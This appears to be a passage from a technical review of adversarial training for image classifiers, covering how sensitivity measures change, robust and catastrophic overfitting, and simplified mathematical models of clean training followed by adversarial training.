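### How adversarial training changes sensitivity

Adversarial training might reduce sensitivity at clean pictures, or it might mainly stop sensitivity from rising as an attack alters them. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Jacobian norm of networks trained on MNIST, both at clean pictures and at pictures perturbed with DeepFool, an attack that looks for roughly the smallest change that alters the prediction.

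| Training method | Norm at clean pictures | Norm at perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 0.030 | 0.055 |

In the ordinary network, the norm was 34% higher at the perturbed pictures than at the clean ones. Adversarial training removed almost all of that rise and left the norm at clean pictures unchanged, so measuring sensitivity only on clean data would not have shown its effect. The Jacobian penalty cut the norm sharply at both clean and perturbed pictures but left a larger proportional rise from clean to perturbed.

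The adversarial training in this experiment seems to have been weak, though. It increased the smallest change that fools the network from only 20.7% to 22.4% of the picture's length on MNIST, and from 1.21% to 1.23% on CIFAR-10. PGD training might well reduce the norm at clean pictures too. In *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023), a Jacobian penalty suppressed the input gradient at adversarial examples more effectively than PGD training did. The penalty targets that kind of quantity directly, so the result doesn't show that the penalised network is harder to fool.

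Sensitivity inside the network can change as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, compare the output of each neuron on a clean picture $x_i$ and on its attacked version $x_i'$:

$$\sigma(F_l^m)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\|F_l^m(x_i)-F_l^m(x_i')\|_1}{\dim F_l^m(x_i)}$$

$F_l^m$ is the output of neuron $m$ in layer $l$ (in a convolutional network, a grid of values), $N$ is the number of pictures, and $\dim$ is the number of values in the grid. They report that adversarial training methods make networks more robust mainly by reducing this quantity. This fits the observation by Zhang, Xu and colleagues that strong attacks mix up the classes in the inner layers of a network trained on clean pictures.

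Neuron sensitivity also has a scaling problem. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output score unchanged but makes the neurons in the first of these layers ten times as sensitive. The measure depends on the attack as well, because an attack that finds only weak perturbations makes neurons look stable even in a network that is not robust.

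### Adding a penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes didn't just measure the Jacobian. They also introduced a penalty on it as a second phase after ordinary training, which is the closest analogue to a late start of adversarial training among sensitivity methods. Their loss adds to the total cross-entropy a term for all $N$ training pictures:

$$\text{Loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|J(x_i)\|_F^2}$$

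They compared this with applying the penalty from the first epoch, and made the same comparison for two related penalties. One acts on the gradient of the loss, and the other (cross-Lipschitz) acts on differences between the gradients of the class scores. The fooling distance in this table is the size of the smallest change DeepFool found that fooled the network on MNIST, as a percentage of the image's norm.

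| Penalty | Accuracy, from the start | Accuracy, second phase | Fooling distance, from the start | Fooling distance, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 99.25% | 99.44% | 23.4% | 24.0% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 98.91% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Jacobian | 98.35% | 98.44% | 32.9% | 34.2% |

The second phase did better in every row. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest that the first phase lets the network train for accuracy alone and that the penalty then changes it only slightly. However, the differences are tiny. The Jacobian penalty's gain in accuracy is nine test digits out of 10,000. The second phase also follows a complete ordinary run, so the delayed networks may simply have trained for longer. Comparisons of late and early adversarial training have the same problem.

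On CIFAR-10, the late penalty raised the fooling distance from 1.21% to 3.42%, and accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.2%. Adding a penalty late can therefore make a network much less sensitive without an obvious loss of clean accuracy. The robustness of these networks is less certain, because the tests used DeepFool, FGSM and an attack that changes one pixel at a time, but not PGD.

### Penalties on output volume

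Wang, Gu and colleagues compared several penalties more closely. They gave each run the same batches of MNIST images and recorded error, sensitivity and adversarial loss throughout training. Their first experiment used a network with two convolutional layers. The baseline run minimised cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. Three other runs each added one further penalty, on the stretching factors of the layers, on the Jacobian, or on the output volume.

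Only the Jacobian run changed method partway through training. It was identical to the baseline up to epoch 41, then used dropout (randomly switching off units) until epoch 59, and applied the Jacobian penalty from epoch 61. Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute the shifts in that run's curves to these stages. They don't mention delaying the other penalties, and none of their runs introduces adversarial examples midway. For most of the networks, the plotted adversarial loss and error were measured but not included in the training loss.

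These are the results on test data at the end of training. The unproven share is the percentage of digits for which a mathematical bound couldn't rule out a successful attack.

| Added penalty | Clean error | Unproven share | Output volume | Jacobian measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92% | 96.6% | 4.6 × 10¹² | 17.5 |
| Layer stretching | 0.95% | 97.5% | 7.1 × 10¹³ | 12.5 |
| Jacobian, from epoch 61 | 2.74% | 71.7% | 4.5 × 10⁷ | 2.8 |
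| Output volume | 2.26% | 12.6% | 5.5 × 10³ | 7.8 |

Adding the Jacobian penalty late in training coincided with a sixfold reduction in the Jacobian measure and a threefold rise in clean error. This run shared its first 41 epochs and its batches with the baseline, so the baseline is almost a matched control. However, the runs also differed in dropout, and the table doesn't separate its effect from the penalty's.

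The measures can also change in opposite directions. The penalty on layer stretching reduced the Jacobian measure by more than a quarter but increased the output volume fifteenfold. Differences in volume look very large because volume multiplies the ranges of all ten outputs. The volume penalty reduced it by a factor of about 800 million, which corresponds to shrinking each range by a factor of about eight.

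The unproven share is an upper limit on robust error, whereas an attack such as PGD gives a lower limit. The baseline's true robust error could be well below 96.6%, because a loose bound can give a high figure even for a network that is robust in practice. The test also favours the volume penalty, which relies on the same kind of bound that produces the 96.6% figure.

A second experiment compared the volume penalty with a method by Kolter and Wong that trains on a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. This experiment used a smaller network, again with the same batches for each run. The share of test examples not proven robust fell from 91.2% for the baseline to 24.5% with the volume penalty and 14.5% with the worst-case method. Clean test error rose from 2.4% to 3.3% and 7.3%, respectively.

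Underfitting explains the high clean error of the worst-case method better than overfitting, which Wang, Gu and colleagues believe was the cause. The method made the network fit the training set less closely. It misclassified 8.0% of clean training digits and a slightly smaller share of test digits, and its unproven share was also higher on the training data. With only one run per method, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

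### Jacobian norms beside clean and robust gaps

Wu and Li used the first-order link to relate a Jacobian penalty to adversarial training. For a per-pixel budget and cross-entropy loss, they show that the first-order approximation of the attacked loss is at most

$$L(x)+\epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{1,1}$$

where $\|J\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in the Jacobian. This limit stays large when the scores are steep, even if a confident network has almost no loss gradient. It can also be much too strict, so their training loss puts an adjustable weight on the penalty.

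Each network had five layers and trained for 1,000 epochs on only 1,000 MNIST digits. Training on so few digits makes generalisation hard and the generalisation gaps large. The robust figures use PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.03, and the weight already includes this budget.

| Penalty weight | Jacobian norm | Clean test accuracy | Clean gap | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
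|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,289 | 89.5% | 10.5 points | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 points |
| 0.001 | 138.9 | 92.7% | 7.3 points | 100% | 87.2% | 12.8 points |
| 0.005 | 76.7 | 92.8% | 7.2 points | 99.7% | 88.7% | 11.0 points |

Both gaps shrank and test accuracy rose as the norm fell, so the smaller gaps reflect a real improvement. Most of the gain in clean test accuracy came with the first, small penalty. Halving the norm again added only 0.1 points to clean test accuracy but 1.5 points to robust test accuracy.

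In the same comparison with a limit on the overall length of the change, a small penalty raised robust test accuracy from 69.2% to 86.7% but also widened the robust gap from 12.6 to 13.3 points. The gap was smaller without the penalty only because robust training accuracy was also low, at 81.8%. A late switch to adversarial training could widen the gap in the same harmless way, by raising robust training accuracy more than robust test accuracy.

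Wu and Li also prove that smaller Jacobian norms tighten an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss. With around 110,000 weights and 1,000 training digits, that bound would be above 10,000 in their experiment, while losses are normally below 10. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem for a link between Jacobian norms and the gap, but they cover one dataset, and the networks were trained with a penalty, not on adversarial examples.

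### Why fitting attacked pictures requires steep scores

The evidence so far suggests that training against attacks makes a network less sensitive, but Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found an opposing effect. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, they derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network that fits its adversarial training examples well. The bound rises with the perturbation budget and with the difficulty of the examples, defined by their average loss under attack over all training epochs.

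A simpler calculation than their proof shows why such a bound should exist. Suppose that two training pictures from different classes lie a distance $D$ apart, and that the network must classify both correctly, with a margin of at least $m$, under any change of length up to $\epsilon$. The difference between the two class scores then has to go from $m$ to $-m$ between the two protected regions, which are only $D-2\epsilon$ apart. Its slope must be at least

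$$\frac{2m}{D-2\epsilon}$$

With $D=2$ and $m=1$, the minimum slope is 1 for clean training, 2 for a budget of 0.5 and 10 for a budget of 0.9. As training error under attack falls, the network fits more of these difficult pairs, including the closest ones, so the required slope increases. A fall in training loss also tends to increase $m$, but the resulting increase in slope may only be rescaling.

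The minimum can rise without the actual constant rising. A clean-trained network may already have slopes far above the minimum, because clean training doesn't prevent its scores from changing sharply right next to a picture. Adversarial training could remove these unnecessary slopes first and only later create steep ones between difficult pictures. Average sensitivity would then fall soon after the switch, while the largest slopes might rise again as the network fits the hardest attacked examples. Liu and colleagues use their bound to help explain robust overfitting, which also appears late in training.

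### Sensitivity before and after a switch

No known study measures sensitivity before and after adversarial examples enter training and compares it with a matched run that stays on clean data. The closest is the Jacobian run of Wang, Gu and colleagues, but it changed a penalty instead of the training examples, and dropout was introduced in between. The fall in sensitivity after a switch to adversarial examples is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one, from separate experiments.

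A control run is important because sensitivity also changes during clean training. If a network's Lipschitz estimate rose by 20% in the ten epochs after adversarial examples were introduced, those examples might have caused the rise, or the rise might have been larger without them. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter could save the network just before introducing the examples and continue training two copies with the same batches and learning rates, one on the clean images and the other on adversarial versions of them.

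Sensitivity would have to be measured at both clean and attacked pictures, because the MNIST results of Jakubovitz and Giryes show a change only at attacked ones. Differences in the scale of the scores could easily distort the comparison, since the clean copy can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores, while the copy that fails on most attacked pictures can lower its loss by shrinking them. Dividing the Jacobian norm by the margin would guard against this.

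## Observations of what happens long after adversarial examples enter

A network often adapts to adversarial examples within a few epochs, but most runs continue for much longer. The extra epochs rarely harm clean training, where test error keeps falling slowly or levels off. In adversarial training, however, robust test error often reaches its lowest point well before the end and then rises for the rest of the run. Training on one-step attacks can fail even faster, losing nearly all robustness in less than an epoch. Almost all the evidence comes from runs that used adversarial examples from the first step, but both failures can distort a comparison between a late start and an early one.

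### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained networks with ten-step PGD and recorded clean and robust test error at every epoch. Their CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate fell tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. The table compares the epoch with the lowest robust test error ("best") with the average of the last five epochs ("final"). SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

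| Dataset | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

At the end of the CIFAR-10 run, the network misclassified about 820 more attacked test images than at its best epoch, but slightly fewer clean ones. Anyone watching only the clean test curve would have concluded that the extra training had helped. Robust training error kept falling while robust test error rose, so the gap between them widened.

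Clean error doesn't always fall. On ImageNet, it rose along with robust error, though these runs continued training published networks and their curves were very noisy. On CIFAR-100, clean error rose by 2.4 points when the attack limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Larger budgets led to a greater loss of robustness late in training, and the loss at 2/255 was fairly mild. Clean training, which has a budget of zero, fits the same trend.

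### The role of the learning-rate drop

In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust test error fell abruptly after the first learning-rate drop, reached its minimum soon afterwards and then rose. The timing was similar in a 200-epoch run by Wei and colleagues, where the best epoch was 108.

To test whether the sudden drop in learning rate caused robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues instead lowered the rate linearly, along a cosine curve or in many small steps. The error curves became smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred, and the lowest robust error was always higher than with a sudden drop. On SVHN, overfitting began before any drop, in a run that started at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after epoch 100. A small learning rate therefore seems to matter more than the drop, perhaps because small updates let the network fit details of individual pictures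 that large updates would undo.

The epoch at which the learning rate dropped made little difference to the lowest robust error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this error was 46.7% with a drop at epoch 100 and 47.4% with a drop at epoch 60. The size of the drop mattered more. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to only 0.05 gave 49.3%, and cutting it to 0.006 gave 46.0%.

### Early stopping and other remedies

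Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with standard remedies for overfitting, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. To stop early, they held out 1,000 training pictures and kept the weights with the lowest robust error on them. The other remedies were penalties on the absolute ($\ell_1$) or squared ($\ell_2$) values of the weights; cutout, which hides a patch of each training picture; mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels; and a semi-supervised method, which adds 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier.

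| Remedy | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, "final" means the selected network. Cutout and mixup reduced the late rise in robust error but hardly changed the best error. Stronger versions of the penalties, cutout and mixup could reduce overfitting further, but only by making the network underfit. Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and even then the robust error varied so much between late epochs that the choice of epoch still mattered.

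With only 1,000 pictures in the validation set, an error rate of 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to identify the single best epoch reliably. A rise of five or eight points is still easy to detect, and the network selected using this set was only 0.2 points worse than the best one.

Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had lower robust error at both the best and the final epoch, but the difference between the two errors remained substantial at every width they tried.

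### A flatter curve with the Muon optimiser

The choice of optimiser can change the late part of the curve considerably. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice, with AdamW and Muon. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that it stretches all directions by about the same amount. These are the results for a ResNet-18 after up to 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, converted to error rates:

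| Optimiser | Robust error, best | Robust error, last | Clean error, best | Clean error, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 54.2% | 58.3% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
| AdamW | 60.4% | 61.4% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Muon | 56.1% | 56.3% | 22.0% | 14.3% |

With Muon, clean error fell by almost eight points after the best epoch, while robust error barely changed. SGD's robust error was about two points lower than Muon's at the best epoch but about two points higher at the last, so their ranking depends on the checkpoint.

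Muon didn't always remove robust overfitting. Yan and colleagues trained the same network against two kinds of attack, one limiting the change to each pixel and the other limiting the sum of all changes. After the best epoch, the share of pictures that fooled the network under at least one attack rose by 1.4 points with Muon and 5.3 points with SGD. They prove that Muon limits how much one update can stretch its input, but this doesn't guarantee small weights and can't by itself explain the flat curve. They also warn that choosing the best checkpoint on a small validation subset may bias the results.

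### Training on easy and hard pictures

Liu and colleagues tested whether robust overfitting comes from particular training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack, then trained ResNet-18 networks on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random ones, with equal numbers from each class.

With PGD training, robust test error rose late in the run on the random pictures but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest pictures, it stayed close to chance throughout. Changing the optimiser or training for up to 600 epochs didn't help, although the longer run eventually fit the training pictures.

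The hardest pictures are unusual examples of their classes, so a network trained only on them might do badly on ordinary test pictures even without adversarial training. Clean training on hard pictures still gave useful test accuracy, which suggests that the attack makes the problem much worse. But Liu and colleagues ranked the pictures separately for each training method, so the two hard sets were not the same.

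They also tracked groups of pictures in a run on the full training set. The loss on the easiest tenth fell quickly at the start. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the harder groups while robust test error rose. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports similar timing. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust training accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest pictures, and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest didn't change.

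Estimates of sensitivity fit this pattern. The upper estimate of the Lipschitz constant was higher after training on the hardest pictures than after training on the easiest, 39 times as high at a budget of 8/255 and 12 times as high at 2/255. In the run on all pictures, the estimate was close to the easy-picture run's early on and later moved towards the hard-picture run's. Because upper estimates are so loose, the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

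Removing the hard pictures is not a good remedy. When Liu and colleagues started from the easiest 10,000 pictures and added harder ones in steps, the networks benefited from the extra data as long as training stopped early. Hard pictures seem to contain useful information that the network learns before it starts to memorise them.

### Pictures that a network can't learn robustly

A learning-rate drop could cause both the fitting of hard pictures and the loss of robustness, so their timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, provide stronger evidence by changing the number of hard pictures directly.

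For each network architecture, the researchers trained 60 models, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They tested each model on adversarial versions of the training images, using the epoch at which its robust test accuracy was highest. An image counted as unlearnable if all 60 models misclassified it and as learnable if none did. For ResNet-18, 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable.

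Lee and Chung then built training sets from the learnable pictures and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the unlearnable share grew, networks trained with PGD lost more robustness late in training and had a wider robust gap. This is the best evidence that hard pictures cause robust overfitting, because Lee and Chung controlled the share directly. They propose that the network can't find a robust feature that identifies these pictures, so it memorises accidental details that an attacker can exploit. They also prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network.

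Which pictures are "unlearnable" depends on the network and the training method. In a much larger WideResNet, only 1,559 pictures were unlearnable, and Lee and Chung conclude that the limit comes from the network's capacity rather than from faulty data. The larger network may also have memorised more of the difficult pictures by its best epoch, so the lower count need not mean that it learned robust features for them. With the same WideResNet, the number of pictures misclassified in all ten runs ranged from about 2,600 to 9,700, depending on the training method.

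### Competing explanations

Memorisation of hard pictures explains much of the evidence, but other accounts give different causes. One is label noise. Some of the hardest pictures in Liu and colleagues' ranking are ambiguous or carry the wrong label. An attack can also make a correct label fit its picture less well. Fitting such labels requires memorisation. Larger networks succeeded on most of the pictures that ResNet-18 couldn't learn, which counts against wrong labels as the main cause, but only if those networks didn't memorise the pictures.

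Wei and colleagues suggest that the network loses features shared by several classes. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals. But they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, which adds to the training loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. It then loses information that would help it resist attacks on new pictures.

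To measure this, they calculate how much each feature $g_j$ in the network's last inner layer contributes to the score of class $i$:

$$A_i(x)=\big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\ldots,g_n(x)W_{in}\big)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the score of class $i$. They average these lists over the attacked test pictures of each class and compare every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with no overlap. In an invented example with three features, cars have contributions (3, 1, 0) and trucks have (3, 0, 1), so their similarity is 0.9. If the contribution of the shared first feature falls to 1 in both lists, the similarity falls to 0.5.

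On CIFAR-10, the sum of the positive similarities rose between epoch 70 and epoch 108, the best epoch, and was much lower at the end of training. The fall between the best and last epochs also appeared with other datasets and architectures. Wei and colleagues then examined test pictures that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last one misclassified. For one car, the best checkpoint used the whole body, including the wheels, while the last one used only the roof.

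These measurements show that shared features become less important as robustness falls, but they don't show which change causes the other. Memorising individual pictures may make a network rely less on shared features, so both explanations could be true.

Results with soft labels don't show which of the three explanations is right either. In distillation, a student network trains on a teacher network's class probabilities (soft labels) instead of on a single correct label. Wei and colleagues found that distillation preserves the shared features and reduces robust overfitting. But soft labels also give the student less reason to memorise hard pictures and make wrong labels less harmful, so all three explanations predict that they help.

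Comparing different teachers is more informative. Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was almost certain about the unlearnable pictures with one that spread its probabilities widely. Across five distillation methods, students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their best epoch, while students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.5. The students' final AutoAttack accuracies were 40.7% and 50.6% respectively, even though the confident teacher was itself more robust. The two teachers also differed in size and training, but Lee and Chung found a similar relationship between uncertainty and student robustness across a larger set of teachers.

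*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* takes a broader view of memorisation.

According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a network in clean training can become so confident about some training pictures that removing them from the training set after the learning-rate drop raises their loss by only 0.01. In adversarial training, the network becomes highly confident about both the clean and attacked versions of the same picture. However, the removal test is weak evidence of memorisation, because a network that had learned from similar pictures would also keep classifying an easy picture correctly.

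Robust overfitting may also come from an imbalance between the attacker and the model. After the learning rate drops, the network can fit the training data more closely, while the attack keeps the same budget and number of steps. The network might then resist the attack on the training pictures by using details that don't carry over to new ones. The learning-rate experiments of Rice and colleagues are consistent with this. But if the attack were too weak, a larger budget should reduce robust overfitting, and raising the budget up to 8/255 increases it. Larger budgets also make more pictures hard to learn, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would strengthen the attack only when the learning rate drops.

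### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting is a gradual loss of robustness on new pictures. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, on both training and test pictures, in a network trained on one-step attacks. Rice and colleagues point out that running PGD on the training pictures reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting. The two can also occur separately. They avoided catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training by using a smaller attack step, but robust error still rose from 53.7% at the best epoch to 59.8% at the end.

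Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, recorded early signs of the failure on MNIST. They followed the ratio

$$R_\epsilon=\frac{\text{loss on attacked pictures}}{\text{loss on clean pictures}}$$

An effective attack raises the loss, so the ratio of loss on attacked pictures to loss on clean ones should be above 1. During FGSM training, this ratio rose at first, then fell rapidly, and dropped below 1 after about 2,000 training steps. From then on, the network had a lower loss on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. With multi-step training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

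The problem also appeared in the validation loss. Vivek and Babu used a separate network, trained on clean images, to make a fixed set of adversarial validation images. The loss on this set began to rise when the ratio began to fall. Because the attacks came from another network, distorted gradients in the network being trained couldn't mask its weakness. To fix the problem, they switched off many randomly chosen units in every layer at the start of training and gradually reduced the number.

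### What finer checkpoints show

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in more detail in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The network remained robust to the FGSM attack used in training, so the training log looked normal.

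Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In checkpoints saved every 25 batches, the steep fall spanned about 75 batches.

Pan measured the similarity between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack on the same pictures. It gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, and was close to zero afterwards. Accuracy under a three-step attack, a weak test, gave no warning because it rose to 86% during the collapse. Pictures with a small margin tended to lose their robustness first, which the average does not show.

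Pan also followed a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights. The averaged network kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to return the network to the robust weights.

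Pan repairs runs by continuing training from the averaged weights when PGD accuracy on the validation set falls sharply. With a modified one-step method, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this repair and none did with it. The repair fails for plain FGSM training because the averaged weights eventually collapse too. Pan's explanation that the weights drift at random therefore applies better to the modified method than to the plain FGSM runs that the detailed measurements come from.

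### The comparison with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a network learns from manipulated training data, such as giving a certain answer whenever a picture contains a small pattern (the trigger). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that one-step attacks can create something similar. In their account, the FGSM change contains a weak pattern typical of the picture's class, and the network learns to recognise that pattern instead of resisting the change. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described on ImageNet.

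To test it, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each change away from the running average for its class. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from a random starting point inside the budget.

| Training and checkpoint | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary, final | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
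| With the extra term, best | 73.6% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 14.6% |
| With the extra term, final | 73.3% | 44.2% | 34.0% | 14.8% |

The extra term prevented the collapse, as the backdoor account predicts, but it might also work by making the attacks more varied. Other evidence is harder to interpret. The FGSM changes for different classes were clearly distinct in a stable network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the network processes the attack separately from the picture's content. But triggers that identify the class should differ between classes, so the backdoor account works only if the changes contain a small class-specific part and are otherwise alike.

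### Judging a delayed start

A comparison between late and early starts should use the best checkpoint from both networks or the last checkpoint from both. Mixing them can create a large apparent advantage where none exists. TRADES, the variant that penalises changes in output, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary PGD training ended at 51.4%. But the TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues tested the best checkpoint of each with the same attack, PGD training had an error of 43.2% and TRADES 45.0%.

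Comparing best checkpoints shows whether a late start improves the most robust network a run can produce. Comparing last checkpoints also includes any difference in robust overfitting, which matters if nobody intends to stop training early. The two comparisons can favour different methods, as with Muon and SGD, so reporting only one may mislead.

The best checkpoint should be chosen by robust validation error. Clean error often keeps falling during robust overfitting, so a rule based on it tends to select too late an epoch. This may have happened in the early-stopped comparisons by Gupta and colleagues. In a late-start run, the same rule can also select an epoch that is far too early, because clean error may be lowest just before the switch, when the network has almost no robustness. The validation attack also needs enough steps, since Pan's three-step test missed a complete collapse.

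Moving the learning-rate drop from epoch 100 to epoch 60 removed 40 epochs of adversarial training at the full rate but raised the ResNet-18's best robust error by only 0.7 points. A late start that removes as many such epochs could therefore leave robust error almost unchanged even if its clean epochs contributed nothing, so it needs a control run without them.

Comparisons that use one-step attacks also need several seeds, because a method can collapse in one run and not in the next. There is little reason to expect clean training to give lasting protection against collapse. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean pictures restored some robustness to multi-step attacks, but the collapse tended to recur. They started from a collapsed network rather than a new one, so the effect of an initial clean phase remains uncertain. Measuring PGD error on training and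 validation pictures at every epoch after the switch would show whether a late start prevents the collapse or only postpones it.

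## Mathematical models of clean training followed by adversarial training

Experiments on real networks rarely show why switching to adversarial examples helps or hurts, so several researchers have studied simplified classifiers whose behaviour they can derive mathematically. Even a linear classifier shows why clean training leaves a network easy to attack.

### Weak features in a linear classifier

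Suppose a linear classifier has one strong feature, with value 1 and weight 1, and 100 weak features, each with value 0.05 and weight 0.1. All of them point to the correct class. The margin on a clean input is

$$1\times 1+100\times 0.1\times 0.05=1.5$$

An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower every feature by 0.1. This reduces the margin by 1.1 (0.1 times the sum of the weights), leaving 0.4. Without the weak features, the clean margin would be only 1.0, but the attacked margin would be 0.9.

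A feature with value $v$ and weight $w$ adds $wv$ to the clean margin and $w(v-\epsilon)$ to the attacked one. Each weak feature adds 0.005 on clean inputs and subtracts 0.005 under attack, because a change of $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves its value from 0.05 to −0.05. Clean training can benefit from every feature with a positive value, whereas adversarial training should drop those with values below $\epsilon$.

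With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, the recorded loss in this example jumps from 0.20 to 0.51 when adversarial examples replace clean ones. Removing the weak features lowers the adversarial loss to 0.34 but raises the clean loss from 0.20 to 0.31. If the perturbation budget grows gradually, the weak features remain useful until the budget passes 0.05.

The example gives no reason to expect a lasting benefit from a clean first phase. The attacked loss of a linear classifier is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With enough training and a suitable learning rate, it reaches the same loss from clean-trained weights as from random ones. Real networks are nonlinear and learn their features, so their starting weights can matter.

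### Exact training curves for a linear model

In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) calculates the whole path of adversarial training for models whose output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs come from two Gaussian distributions that vary along the same directions. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one new example, and the attack finds the exact worst-case change to that example within a limit on the change's overall length.

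When the number of inputs $d$ is large and the number of training steps is proportional to it, random fluctuations largely cancel out. The loss then follows the solution of a system of differential equations, with a discrepancy that shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. The starting weights can be any nonzero weights of bounded length, so they can come from a phase of clean training.

The formulas are simplest when the model predicts a number by least squares and the inputs form a single cloud centred on zero. If $r$ is the root-mean-square error on clean inputs and $\|\theta\|$ the length of the weight vector, the clean loss is $r^2/2$ and the attacked loss is

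$$\frac12\Big(r^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\epsilon\,r\|\theta\|+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2\Big)$$

Suppose that the inputs vary equally in all directions, the labels contain no noise and the true weights have length 1. Clean training has reduced $r$ to 0.2 with $\|\theta\|=1$, and the attack budget is 1. When adversarial training begins, the recorded loss jumps from 0.02 to 0.68. The best weights under attack are half as long as the true ones and give an attacked loss of 0.45 and a clean loss of 0.125.

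The lasting effect depends on the budget. In this example, the true weights are also the best ones under attack for budgets below about 0.80, so adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy. Above about 1.25, the best weights are all zero and the model learns nothing. This resembles the failed MNIST runs of Shaeiri and colleagues at large budgets. They got those runs to train by raising the budget gradually, but that wouldn't help here because the attacked loss has only one minimum.

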